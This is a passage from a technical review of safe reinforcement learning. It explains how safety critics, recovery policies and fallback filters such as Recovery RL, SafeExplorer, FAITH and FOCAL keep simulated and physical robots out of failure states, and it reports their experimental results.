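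An exact safety critic for the current policy instead separates states by whether that policy will stay safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) proves that a closely related critic is zero exactly on the current policy's feasible set. For the driver who brakes at no more than 4 m/s², such a critic is positive at 30 metres. This correctly predicts a crash under the current policy, but it does not show that braking harder could prevent it.

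Randomness makes the margin less useful. Ganai and colleagues explain that the reachability equation then gives no meaningful value for strict constraints, because most states carry some chance of a violation. The yes-or-no version still works, and without a discount it gives the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve.

### How well programs learn the boundary

Researchers can check a learned boundary directly only where they can also compute the true one. Yu and colleagues did this for an object that moves along a line with limited acceleration, much like the braking car. The feasible set of their learned policy closely matched the viability kernel from a numerical solver. Hao and colleagues tested their critic on a braking car, and its boundary followed the true one over most combinations of distance and speed. The larger errors were in regions the car had rarely explored. A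 cautious agent rarely visits states near a collision, so its critic may be least accurate in those states, where errors matter most.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a policy could perform well while staying inside the learned set. They trained one policy to maximize reward, with a penalty weight for each state that rises when the policy's reachability value there is positive. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted heights of 0.5 to 1.5. The trained policy stayed within the limits and otherwise tracked the circle accurately. A method based on a hand-designed safety function also avoided violations, but its quadrotor only moved horizontally, because the function ruled out too many viable states. Yu and colleagues report that their method had more violations early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible set instead of keeping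 well inside it.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Recovery RL has the opposite problem. Its critic marks many viable states as dangerous because it rates the task policy, which has little skill at first. They compare this to a beginner who has driven off narrow roads several times and concludes that the roads themselves are dangerous. Their method, DEA-RRL, trains the critic to rate the recovery policy instead, so the critic estimates whether a skilled policy could still take over and keep the agent safe.

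They prove that this is enough to avoid dead ends in a deterministic system if the critic is exact, the recovery policy is optimal and the agent starts in a viable state. The proof assumes that every doomed state leads to failure within H steps. In a version of the critic that gives immediate failure a value of 1, any action that enters a doomed state then has a value of at least γ^H, and every viable state has an action with value 0. A threshold of γ^H therefore blocks every action that would doom the agent and leaves at least one action available in every viable state.

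For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the critic and recovery policy on two million recorded steps, half of them from random actions. They then compared DEA-RRL with Recovery RL on five simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ended the episode:

| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, DEA-RRL | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
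| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

DEA-RRL earned far more reward on three tasks and had fewer training violations on four. After training, however, its violation rate on CarGoal1 was 9.1%, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL. When Zhang and colleagues changed only which policy the critic rates, the agent remained overcautious and earned little reward, so that change alone does not explain the gains. The full method also avoids using the critic to rate actions that are missing from the recorded data, where its estimates are unreliable. The experiments measured rewards and violations, not how closely the learned boundary matched the true one.

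A policy that stays just inside the boundary has little room for error, and Massiani and colleagues studied a way to keep it further away. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind SQRL, adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. If four actions are viable, a safe policy can earn a bonus of up to ln 4 (about 1.39) at that step. If one of the four leads to failure, the maximum drops to ln 3 (about 1.10). The bonus therefore steers the policy towards states with many viable actions, which usually lie away from the boundary.

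They tested this on a simulated pendulum that started upright and failed if it tilted beyond 90 degrees. The reward encouraged a tilt of 40 degrees, which was outside the viability kernel because the motor was too weak to hold the pendulum there. All the trained policies tilted the pendulum towards the target but kept it inside the kernel. Those trained with a larger entropy bonus kept it more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but its gait was slower and it sometimes learned to stand still.

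In both experiments, the policies learned from a penalty to avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues note that if the penalty applies only at failure, its minimum size grows exponentially with the length of the longest path through doomed states. For example, the braking car makes ten decisions a second, and at 20 metres it is about 14 steps from crashing. At γ = 0.7, discounting over those steps leaves only 0.7% of the crash penalty, so the penalty would have to be about 150 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one.

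All these methods need data about failures or near-failures, which is expensive to collect on a real machine. Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele and colleagues, addresses this by learning a model of the system's physics and training a safety filter inside that model. The filter has to keep the agent away from failures and from regions where the model is uncertain, so at first it confines the agent to a small, familiar part of the kernel. As the agent collects more data there, the model improves and the filter becomes less restrictive.

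Over ten runs of each experiment, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with the other methods tested. On a task in which a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of its permitted range, it failed at most once per run. It also worked on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables, far too many to cover with a grid. There it earned about as much reward as an established safe-learning method, but less than a model-based method without safety measures. Its performance stopped improving early, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expanding the familiar region when there are so many variables. The method also needs an initial set of recorded data, and the failure counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting it.

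## Recovery actions and how often they work

From a viable state, some policy can avoid failure forever. The robot may not have learned that policy, though, or the safety critic may call for it too late. The claim that a recovery action is available can therefore mean four different things. The car from the previous section, which is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and needs at least 25 metres to stop, illustrates them:

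1. A recovery exists. At 30 metres from the wall, full braking stops the car. At 20 metres, nothing does.
2. The agent has learned it. A driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 metres, and so crashes from 30 metres even though a recovery exists.
3. The critic calls for it in time. The alarm has to come more than 25 metres from the wall if the driver will brake fully, and more than 50 metres from it if the driver will brake gently.
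4. It works when executed. A driver who brakes fully and in time can still crash if the tyres hit a patch of oil.

A successful rescue is evidence that all four claims held on that occasion. After a crash, researchers know only that at least one claim failed, and they have to record more than the number of crashes to find out which.

### Single actions, recovery policies, resets and designed controllers

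The simplest kind of recovery is a single corrective action. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, built a memory of such actions. Their program measures danger on a scale from 0 to 1, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle, and treats 0.5 or more as dangerous. Whenever one action brings the measure below 0.5, the program stores that action with a description of the state. The next time the robot is in danger, the program looks up the actions stored for similar states. If the proposed action is among them, the robot executes it. Otherwise the program substitutes the stored action that earned the most reward.

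Hsu and colleagues added this memory to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and it reduced failures during training by between 44% and 94% on six simulated tasks. Every stored action has worked at least once in a similar state, which is direct evidence that the agent has learned a recovery. But the method is poorly suited to long recoveries. The car has to brake for 2.5 seconds, which takes 25 decisions at ten per second, and the program would store only the decision that brought the danger measure below 0.5.

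A recovery policy can handle longer rescues because it chooses a new action at every step until the risk is low again. Recovery RL uses such a policy.

A full reset requires the robot to return to where it started as well as stay safe. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a reset policy alongside the task policy. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes the reset policy as taking over when its own value function predicts that the robot could not get back from a state. The task policy therefore learns only behaviour that the reset policy can undo. This rules out some harmless tasks. For example, a cooking robot can stop safely after cracking an egg, but it cannot restore the egg. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that requiring full resets can be impractical or inefficient, and they designed Recovery RL to return the robot only to a nearby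 safe state.

Engineers can also design the recovery themselves, for example as an emergency stop or a planner that uses a model of the robot's physics to compute its next few moves. The agent then doesn't have to learn the recovery, and engineers can certify the states from which some of these controllers work. A designed controller can still fail if the alarm comes too late or the real robot behaves differently from the model.

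### Recovery RL step by step

Recovery RL starts with examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated gripper has to lift a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any. For this task, they guided the gripper to the red block and added random noise to its commands once it was close. This gave them 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained a failure.

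The program trains the critic and the recovery policy on these examples before the agent starts the task. The examples show how failures happen but need not include any recoveries, so the recovery policy has to use the critic's values to choose actions that avoid failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two versions of this policy. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest critic value. The model-based version learns to predict the robot's movements, simulates many sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk.

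During the task, the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's value for a proposed action is above ε, and the program keeps updating the critic and both policies. It records each result twice, with the proposed action in the task policy's data and the executed action in the data for the critic and the recovery policy. When the task policy's data listed the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed the task.

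The switching rule does not check the replacement action, whose critic value may also be above ε. It relies on the recovery policy to propose a safer action. The critic evaluates the task and recovery policies together, so an unskilled task policy still raises its values, which is the weakness that Zhang and colleagues criticised.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. They scored every method by adding 1 to both its total successes and its total failures, then dividing successes by failures, so 100 successes and 4 failures give a score of 20.2. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. They also tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to use only camera images to move the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching printed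 obstacles. Over three runs, Recovery RL scored about 3 times as high as the next best method tested on the robot.

Training on the failure examples beforehand was essential in the block task, although 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000. Updating the critic and recovery policy during the task mattered less.

The block tasks also give some evidence about whether the agent had learned a recovery. The model-based version did much better than the model-free one, although both learned from the same examples. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. But the two versions also used different thresholds and discounts, so they may have switched to recovery at different times.

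### Where Recovery RL's failures occurred

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each failure occurred. Failures on the two simplest navigation tasks were too rare to be informative. The table shows the share of failures on the other tasks that occurred under the recovery policy.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
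| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block (Object Extraction) | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| da Vinci robot, from camera images | 0% | not tested |

On the da Vinci robot, every failure happened while the task policy was in control. The critic had not triggered a recovery, so these failures don't show whether the recovery policy would have worked. Similarly, with model-based recovery, 73% of the failures in the moving obstacle task came without an alarm.

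In Object Extraction, almost every failure came after an alarm. Thananjeyan and colleagues warn that their count attributes failures to the recovery policy even when the alarm came too late. If the car's alarm sounds at 20 metres, even a perfect driver hits the wall with the brakes fully on, and the count still records a recovery failure. The 95% and 98% figures therefore show that the critic eventually detected the danger, but not whether recovery was still possible by then or whether a better recovery policy would have used the time that remained.

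Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that when a recovery is hard to learn, the alarm could call a human supervisor instead. That would help only if the alarm came early enough for the person to act.

The percentages also don't measure how often recoveries work, because they leave out the successful ones. Suppose a recovery policy takes control 1,000 times and fails 10 times, and the agent fails once more without an alarm. The recovery policy was in control during 10 of the 11 failures, or 91%, even though 99% of its interventions succeeded.

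### Learning to recover before learning the task

A recovery action can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) reports this in a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The researchers trained a critic on random movements, then trained a recovery policy to lower the critic's values, before training the task policy. When an obstacle stood between the robot and the target, the task policy drove the robot forwards and the recovery policy drove it back. The robot moved back and forth at the edge of the risky area, sometimes even after training had finished.

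To fix this, they gave the task policy a bonus for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's in risky states. They then tested the task policies with the recovery policy switched off. Safety violations averaged 15.8 for a policy trained without any protection, 8.0 for one trained with the recovery policy, and 4.3 or 5.8 with the bonus, depending on its exact form. The task policy had therefore learned some of the recovery behavior itself.

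Wang and colleagues also tested which signal should trigger the recovery policy. A critic that rated random movements led to more reward and fewer violations than the robot's true distance from the nearest obstacle, and a critic that rated the recovery policy did worst. This is evidence against the choice of Zhang and colleagues, who had their critic rate the recovery policy. The difference may be because random movements are dangerous even at some distance from an obstacle, so a critic that rates them gives a warning early enough to leave time for an imperfect recovery, while the risk estimate for a skilled recovery policy stays low until a rescue is nearly impossible. Wang and colleagues point instead to the shape of the critic's values, which fell off evenly around obstacles only when the critic was trained on random movements.

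### How SafeExplorer works

Daneshmand and colleagues measured the success of recoveries more directly. Their method, SafeExplorer, uses a hand-designed rule instead of a learned critic to decide when to start a recovery. The rule depends on how far the robot's height and tilt are from those of its normal upright pose. A recovery policy takes over from the task policy when this distance exceeds a certain radius, and keeps control until the robot is back within it. The radius starts small and grows steadily during training, which gives the task policy more freedom as it improves.

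For each robot, Daneshmand and colleagues trained the recovery policy to make the robot stand and steady itself from a wide range of random poses. They then kept that policy fixed while training the task policy.

SafeExplorer builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from actions chosen by the policy it is updating. Recovery actions break this condition because a separate recovery policy chooses them. A common correction reweights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, but a deterministic recovery policy has no probability density from which to compute that ratio.

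Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the ratio altogether. The probability of a whole run is a product of three parts: the task policy's choices inside the region, the recovery policy's choices outside it, and the physics. Only the first part depends on the task policy's parameters θ. The gradient of the expected return J, which gives the direction in which to change θ, is therefore

∇J = E[R × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)]

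where R is the discounted return of the whole run and the sum covers only the steps inside the region. What happens during a recovery still affects R, but the formula never treats a recovery action as the task policy's own choice. The formula is exact, although the full algorithm adds PPO's usual approximations.

SafeExplorer also changes the value assigned to a state in which a recovery begins. For learning purposes, the robot receives no reward during a recovery. If the recovery succeeds after k steps, the starting state is worth γ^k times the value of the state in which the task policy resumes, where γ is the discount on rewards. With γ = 0.99, a recovery of 20 steps preserves 82% of that value, while one of 159 steps, the average on one of the robots, preserves 20%. Long recoveries therefore penalize the task policy even when they succeed. This calculation is exact only if both the physics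 and the recovery policy are deterministic.

Finally, the task policy learns to imitate the recovery policy, but only from successful recoveries, not those that ended in a fall.

### Falls on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, a four-legged robot; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a robot dog with 12 joints. They trained each method ten times, each with a different random seed. They also adapted Recovery RL to PPO, using the same recovery policies and distance rule as SafeExplorer. The table's first three columns of numbers show average falls over a full training run. The last column comes from one SafeExplorer run per robot.

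| Robot | PPO without recovery | Adapted Recovery RL | SafeExplorer | Recoveries that ended in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 1,298 | 15 | 0.2% |
| Ant | 37,600 | 51,987 | 866 | 8.7% |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 1,753 | 830 | at most 3.0% |

Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1, and its final reward was as high or higher. These counts leave out the falls that occurred while the recovery policies were learning, which numbered 168 on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. If all of those falls are counted against a single training run, the factors drop to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. A designer can still benefit by training the recovery policy where falls do little harm and reusing it for many tasks.

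Falls can also be prevented without a recovery policy. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) trains a single policy under a limit on falls. It averaged 17 falls on HalfCheetah and 838 on Ant, about the same as SafeExplorer, but it earned less than half as much reward on Ant. On Go1 it averaged 37,364 falls, more than twice as many as PPO.

Daneshmand and colleagues logged every state in which the recovery policy took over, then replayed the recovery from each one to measure how often recoveries ended in a fall. This tests whether a recovery works from the states in which the robot needs it, but not whether a better controller could have prevented the remaining falls.

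Falls on HalfCheetah increased when random noise was added to every action during execution, including recovery actions. In these runs, which used a larger final radius, average falls rose from 164 without noise to 182 at a noise level of 0.05 and 388 at 0.10. At 0.20, which is comparable in size to the recovery actions, there were 1,659 falls and the final reward collapsed.

### The feedback cycle on Ant

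The recovery policy for Ant was the weakest. Daneshmand and colleagues think it did not correct forcefully enough because its training penalised large motor commands, but they did not train a stronger policy to check. If they are right, a recovery often existed that the policy had not learned.

On Ant, the adapted Recovery RL led to more falls than PPO without recovery, and earned a final reward of 76, compared with 259 for PPO and 2,698 for SafeExplorer. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a feedback cycle in which the task policy enters a risky state, the recovery policy takes over and often fails, and the episode ends. The task policy never learns to avoid such states or to steady itself in them, so it soon enters another. Halving the radius reduced the falls to 15,628, but the robot still did not learn the task.

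This result does not fully test the original Recovery RL, because the adapted version has no learned critic and uses the relabelled actions in a type of algorithm they were not designed for. Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling is sound in the original, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. The experiment shows that relabelling combined with PPO fails when the recovery policy is weak.

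Imitating only successful recoveries seems to break the cycle. SafeExplorer reached a reward of 2,250 on Ant in all ten runs, while the variants without this feature reached it in at most two. With the same recovery policy, 91.3% of recoveries on Ant succeeded when the feature was used, compared with 70.4% when it was not. The robot also needed fewer recoveries, 16,366 instead of 35,150. These recovery figures come from one run of each variant. They suggest that a recovery policy's success rate also depends on the task policy that hands over to it, because the task policy determines how difficult the recoveries are.

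The timing of the handover matters just as much. When Daneshmand and colleagues kept the radius at a quarter of its normal maximum throughout training, Ant fell only 4 times on average. The same weak recovery policy was nearly always good enough if it took over early. But the reward was only 990, about what the robot earns for staying upright in one place for a 1,000-step episode.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the trained policies with the recovery policy switched off, using runs with a somewhat larger radius. On Ant, the SafeExplorer policy earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times, while the PPO policy earned 299 and fell 939 times. SafeExplorer's task policy had learned to stay upright on its own. On Go1, it still relied on the recovery policy for about 5% of steps at the end of training, and its reward was about 11% lower with the recovery policy switched off.

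### When a recovery controller is worse than none

Daneshmand and colleagues also studied Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that falls quickly and often. PPO averaged 37,954 falls, or about one every 210 steps.

Their first attempt failed because of the alarm. The distance rule combined height and tilt, but a walker whose legs gave way hit the ground at a distance of about 0.55. Once the radius had grown beyond that, a collapsing walker counted as safe until it had fallen. In 61% of the falls, the recovery policy never took over during the episode. One of the recovery policies in these runs could rescue the walker from 96–99% of test states, so the agent had learned a good recovery, but the alarm did not trigger it.

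The distance was then rescaled to reach 1 at the moment of a fall, whether the walker collapsed or tipped over. After this change, each reduction in the maximum radius triggered the alarm earlier and led to fewer falls, from 29,984 at a radius of 0.8 to 17,722 at 0.4 and 9,634 at 0.2. At the smallest radius, the walker earned 25% less reward than with PPO. It also depended heavily on the recovery policy, and switching that policy off cut its reward from 636 to 260.

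Using this smallest radius, Daneshmand and colleagues compared three recovery policies of different quality. They measured quality by catch rate, the share of 200 saved states from which a policy brings the walker back inside the alarm boundary. To collect these states, they let the walker move without protection and saved states in which it had just crossed the boundary. Without intervention, in 88% to 97% of such states, the walker fell, usually within 20 steps. A good recovery policy can rescue the walker from nearly all of the states, so most are not doomed in the sense of the previous section, although Daneshmand and colleagues call them that.

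| Recovery policy | Average falls in training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Catch rate 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Catch rate 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A recovery policy that caught the walker 72% of the time led to about three times as many falls as having none. If each crossing of the boundary is independent, the walker falls about once every 33 crossings at a catch rate of 97%, but more than once every 4 crossings at 72%. The task policy also gets little chance to improve, because the recovery policy takes over at every crossing and the episode soon ends. With PPO alone, the walker learns to walk, so it falls less often as training goes on.

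The harm also depends on how often the alarm triggers a recovery, and a weak recovery policy did the most damage when the alarm worked well. Under the original distance rule, which rarely triggered a recovery, the policy with the 58% catch rate led to only 1.1 to 1.45 times as many falls as PPO.

Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a controller's catch rate before task training begins. This test shows whether the agent has learned a recovery that works from the states where the alarm would trigger it. It takes few resources, and on Walker2D it predicted the outcome of task training, whereas the reward that the recovery policies had earned in their own training did not.

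The evidence for this screening test comes from three recovery policies on one simulated robot. The lowest acceptable catch rate could be anywhere between 72% and 97%, and it probably differs between robots and alarm settings. The test also uses states reached by an unprotected walker, whereas in training the states will come from the task policy. On Ant, the choice of task policy alone changed one recovery policy's success rate by 21 percentage points, so a controller that passes the test may still do worse in training. On a physical robot, collecting the test states would cause falls, and returning the robot to exactly the same state to try a second controller would be much harder than in a simulator.

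## When no safe action exists

In a doomed state no action leads to safety, but the control software still has to send a command to the motors. The software can't detect such a state directly and can only observe that no candidate action passes the filter's test. That can also happen in a viable state, if the critic is wrong or the software has not tried the right action.

### The least risky action

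When no candidate action passes the safety critic's check, SQRL takes the least risky one. This usually steadied the robot in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, so failure must still have been avoidable in most of those states.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the same fallback, and their threshold formula can make it the normal case. The program recalculates the threshold for each round of training:

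ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − V)

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure and V is the average failure rate in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 0.05, ε is 0.0005. With a failure rate of 0.2, ε is −0.001, and every action fails the test because probabilities can't be negative. But this makes little difference to the choice of action, because the program executes the candidate with the lowest value in either case.

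The fallback works only if the critic ranks the candidate actions well. The doomed car 20 metres from the wall crashes after 14 steps if it brakes fully and after 10 if it coasts. When failure is certain, an exact critic outputs γ^T, where T is the number of steps left. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.87 for braking and 0.90 for coasting, so the rule selects braking, which also cuts the impact speed from 20 m/s to 9 m/s. With γ = 1, both values are 1, so the critic cannot rank the two actions. A network whose outputs have saturated near 1 has almost the same problem, because the small differences that remain are mostly approximation error. In a critic with little training, even large differences may be meaningless.

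In a deterministic system, when every action leads to failure, an exact critic ranks actions only by how soon failure comes, not by how bad it is. A stumbling robot might postpone its fall by running faster and then hit the ground harder. A yes-or-no failure signal doesn't record how hard the robot falls, so it can't penalize this choice.

Drawing more candidates also makes it more likely that one of them is the rescuing action. If the policy chooses that action with probability 0.01, 16 draws include it 15% of the time and 100 draws include it 63% of the time. But more draws also give the program more chances to pick an action whose risk the critic underestimates. If 100 candidates all have a true risk of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the critic's lowest estimate will be about 0.25 on average. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' training method partly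 counteracts this. It raises the critic's values for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, so unfamiliar candidates tend to look riskier than familiar ones.

### FAITH: limiting harm that is unavoidable

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate goal for doomed states. It measures harm with the reachability margin h(s), which is larger for more serious violations. From a viable state, the goal is to earn as much reward as possible without any violation. From a doomed state, the goal is to minimise the peak harm, the highest value of h on the path ahead.

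FAITH trains three networks for safety. A critic estimates the lowest peak harm that any policy could achieve after a given action, which is the reachability value applied to actions. A backup policy learns to choose the action with the lowest critic value, and the critic's training targets use its choices. A filter network takes the task policy's proposed action and outputs the action a that the robot executes. Training adjusts the filter to minimise

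‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ × max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where Q is the critic's value, δ is a safety margin, and λ is a penalty weight that grows during training.

If some action has a value of −δ or less, the second term can be zero, and the filter learns to make the smallest change that makes it zero. If no action has such a value, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ makes the filter favour the action with the least predicted harm. The program therefore never has to check whether a safe action exists or switch to a different controller.

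Zhang, Singh and colleagues also prove that if the filter minimises the expression exactly, the predicted harm of its choice exceeds the lowest possible value by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between any two actions. The least harmful action lies at most D from the proposal, so its first term is at most D², and the filter's choice cannot have a higher total than that action. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, D² is 4, so λ = 100 keeps the predicted harm within 0.04 of the minimum. For 29 such commands, D² is 116, and the same bound requires λ = 2,900.

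The task policy learns from reward alone, with the filter in place. It can therefore adapt to the filter's corrections, and its objective has no safety term that would conflict with the reward.

In the simplest test, a point moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward draws it towards positions 2 units away. Of 4,096 starting states, 350 were doomed. From viable starts, FAITH never broke the limit, and its return was −220.6, close to the optimal controller's −219.4. From doomed starts, it braked at once, and its average peak harm of 0.150 equalled the optimum. PPO with a large penalty for violations did as well from doomed starts. FAITH's results depended heavily on λ. When the maximum λ was a quarter of its usual value, almost every run from a viable start ended in a violation, and the average peak harm rose to 0.33.

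An experiment on a simulated car compared the filter network with a search that used the same critic. When the proposed action failed the safety test, the search sampled 1,025 actions and took the nearest acceptable one, or the one with the lowest critic value if none was acceptable. The search took 18 times as long as the filter network and stayed safe in 96.9% of episodes, compared with 100% for the filter network, possibly because a search over so many samples tends to find the critic's errors. Training the task policy without the filter lowered the return from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes to 98.4%.

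The main test placed a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints near a region that a person might occupy. The robot fails if any part of it enters the region, but not if it falls over. It can therefore avoid failure by falling away from the region, whereas any fall would count as failure for SQRL's quadruped.

With FAITH, the walking robot stayed out of the region in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. In a harder version, where a push knocked the robot off balance at the start of each run, FAITH's safety rate was 85.5%, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% for the safest setting of a conventional filter that models the robot as a single moving body. FAITH earned about 30% less reward than the conventional filter because it sacrificed the robot's balance to keep it away from the region.

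In runs where every method failed, FAITH's deepest intrusion into the region averaged 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the conventional filter and 0.253 without a filter. The difference between the two filters is weak evidence that FAITH limits harm better, because FAITH failed in only about 600 runs, which is the most the comparison can cover, and its intrusions had a standard deviation of 0.184. Zhang, Singh and colleagues avoid calling these starting states doomed, since another controller might have succeeded.

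They also demonstrated the method on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, which stayed upright after a light push and fell away from a protected area after a strong one. They did not measure failure rates.

### FOCAL: the same division with recorded data

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to a program that learns only from recorded data. Its method, FOCAL, trains one critic for reward and another for hazard. The hazard critic outputs a positive value when it predicts that a violation is unavoidable.

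A generative network then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with an adjustment that depends on the state. Training shifts the network's actions towards higher predicted reward where the hazard critic predicts that safety is possible, and towards lower predicted hazard where it predicts that a violation is unavoidable. No recorded step receives both adjustments, so the designer does not have to weigh reward against safety. If the critic's ratings of a recorded state and action disagree, the program leaves that step out.

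Many earlier methods copy recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage, which is how much better it is than the average action. This weighting also magnifies errors in the estimate exponentially. With a scale setting of 1, overestimating the advantage by 3 multiplies an action's weight by about 20. FOCAL follows the critic's slope directly, and Keswani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's error.

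During operation, the network generates 16 candidate actions. The program considers those with a hazard value of zero or less and executes the one with the highest predicted reward. If none qualifies, it executes the candidate with the lowest hazard.

As the hazard rises, FOCAL also samples closer to the centre of the network's distribution, which makes the candidate actions more alike. This favours familiar actions, for which the critic is more reliable, but it could exclude an unusual recovery action. On a car navigation task, the average cost was 0.80 times the permitted limit with this adjustment, and between 1.36 and 1.63 times the limit when the amount of variety was fixed at each of three levels.

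FOCAL's average cost stayed within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. Of the seven other methods, only FISOR, an earlier method based on reachability, did the same. The limits allow an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, so a method can stay within them and still commit some violations. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on average in two of the three groups of tasks. In the third, which involved driving, it earned about the same reward, but its cost was nearly three times FISOR's.

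The effect of drawing more candidates varied. On a simulated hopping robot, using 16 candidates instead of 1 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut the cost from 0.40 to zero. On a two-legged walker, using 64 candidates instead of 1 lowered the cost from 0.50 to 0.31, but also the reward from 0.75 to 0.69.

Keswani and colleagues also compared the hazard critic's ratings with what happened later in each episode. On three tasks, the critic rated the executed action as safe on 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps at or before a violation, so the fallback was not used on those steps.

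The opposite error occurs when the critic rates an executed action as unsafe but no violation follows. The program executes an action rated unsafe only when all 16 candidates fail the test, so each of these errors is also a use of the fallback rule. Across five tasks, the fallback was used on 9% to 32% of the steps that had no later violation. On one drone task, the error rates imply that it was used on about 38% of all steps, and that roughly three-quarters of those steps had no later violation. For most of these states, a violation within the episode was therefore not inevitable. Either the critic raised a false alarm or the least hazardous candidate was a successful recovery, and the error rates are not enough to tell which.

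FOCAL's harm function has only two values, −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation. In a doomed state, its critic can therefore score a later violation as less hazardous, but not a milder one. With FOCAL's discount of 0.99, a certain violation has a hazard value of about 23.7 if it is 5 steps away and 14.7 if it is 50 steps away, regardless of severity. FAITH's measure of intrusion is more informative about severity, but a designer must be able to define and measure intrusion.

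### Failure within a known horizon

Other methods try to keep the agent out of states that have no safe action. They don't assume that every state has one, but each makes some other assumption.

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), a 2021 method, uses a learned model to look ahead and penalises paths that end in failure. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues explain in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) that SMBPO assumes an agent that enters a doomed state will fail within a given number of steps, H.

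A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that failure ends the episode with a penalty C. An agent in a doomed state can collect at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) before it fails, and the penalty then counts for at least γ^H × C. In a deterministic system, entering a doomed state is therefore never worthwhile if

C > (1 − γ^H) / (γ^H × (1 − γ))

At 20 m/s, the car can delay an unavoidable crash by less than 2.5 seconds, or 25 decisions (H = 25). With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 29 is then enough. The penalty would have to be about 173 for H = 100 and about 2.3 million for H = 1,000.

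The designer has to know H, which can be large. A drone without enough battery to reach any landing site will crash, but it can circle for many minutes first. DEA-RRL also assumes that H is known, since it uses γ^H as its threshold.

Sue and colleagues propose a filter that does not need H. Its penalty for failing at step t of an episode is 1 / (γ^t × (1 − γ)), which grows as fast as discounting shrinks it. The exact value function is then positive in every viable state and negative in every doomed one, so zero can serve as the threshold. For a simulated point with limited acceleration, the safe set learned with this threshold lay entirely inside the true one. On a navigation task, Sue and colleagues instead used a threshold of 67.38, found by a parameter search.

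However, their method assumes a maximum episode length, which keeps the penalty finite. If a doomed state leads to failure only after the episode would have ended, it counts as safe. The episode length therefore serves much the same purpose as H. It also leads to equally large penalties. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for failing at step 1,000 is again about 2.3 million.

### A verified way back

A filter can also check that the agent can still return to safety after every action. Two recent methods start from a small control-invariant region, such as the states in which the car is parked. The agent may leave the region as long as a backup controller could still bring it back.

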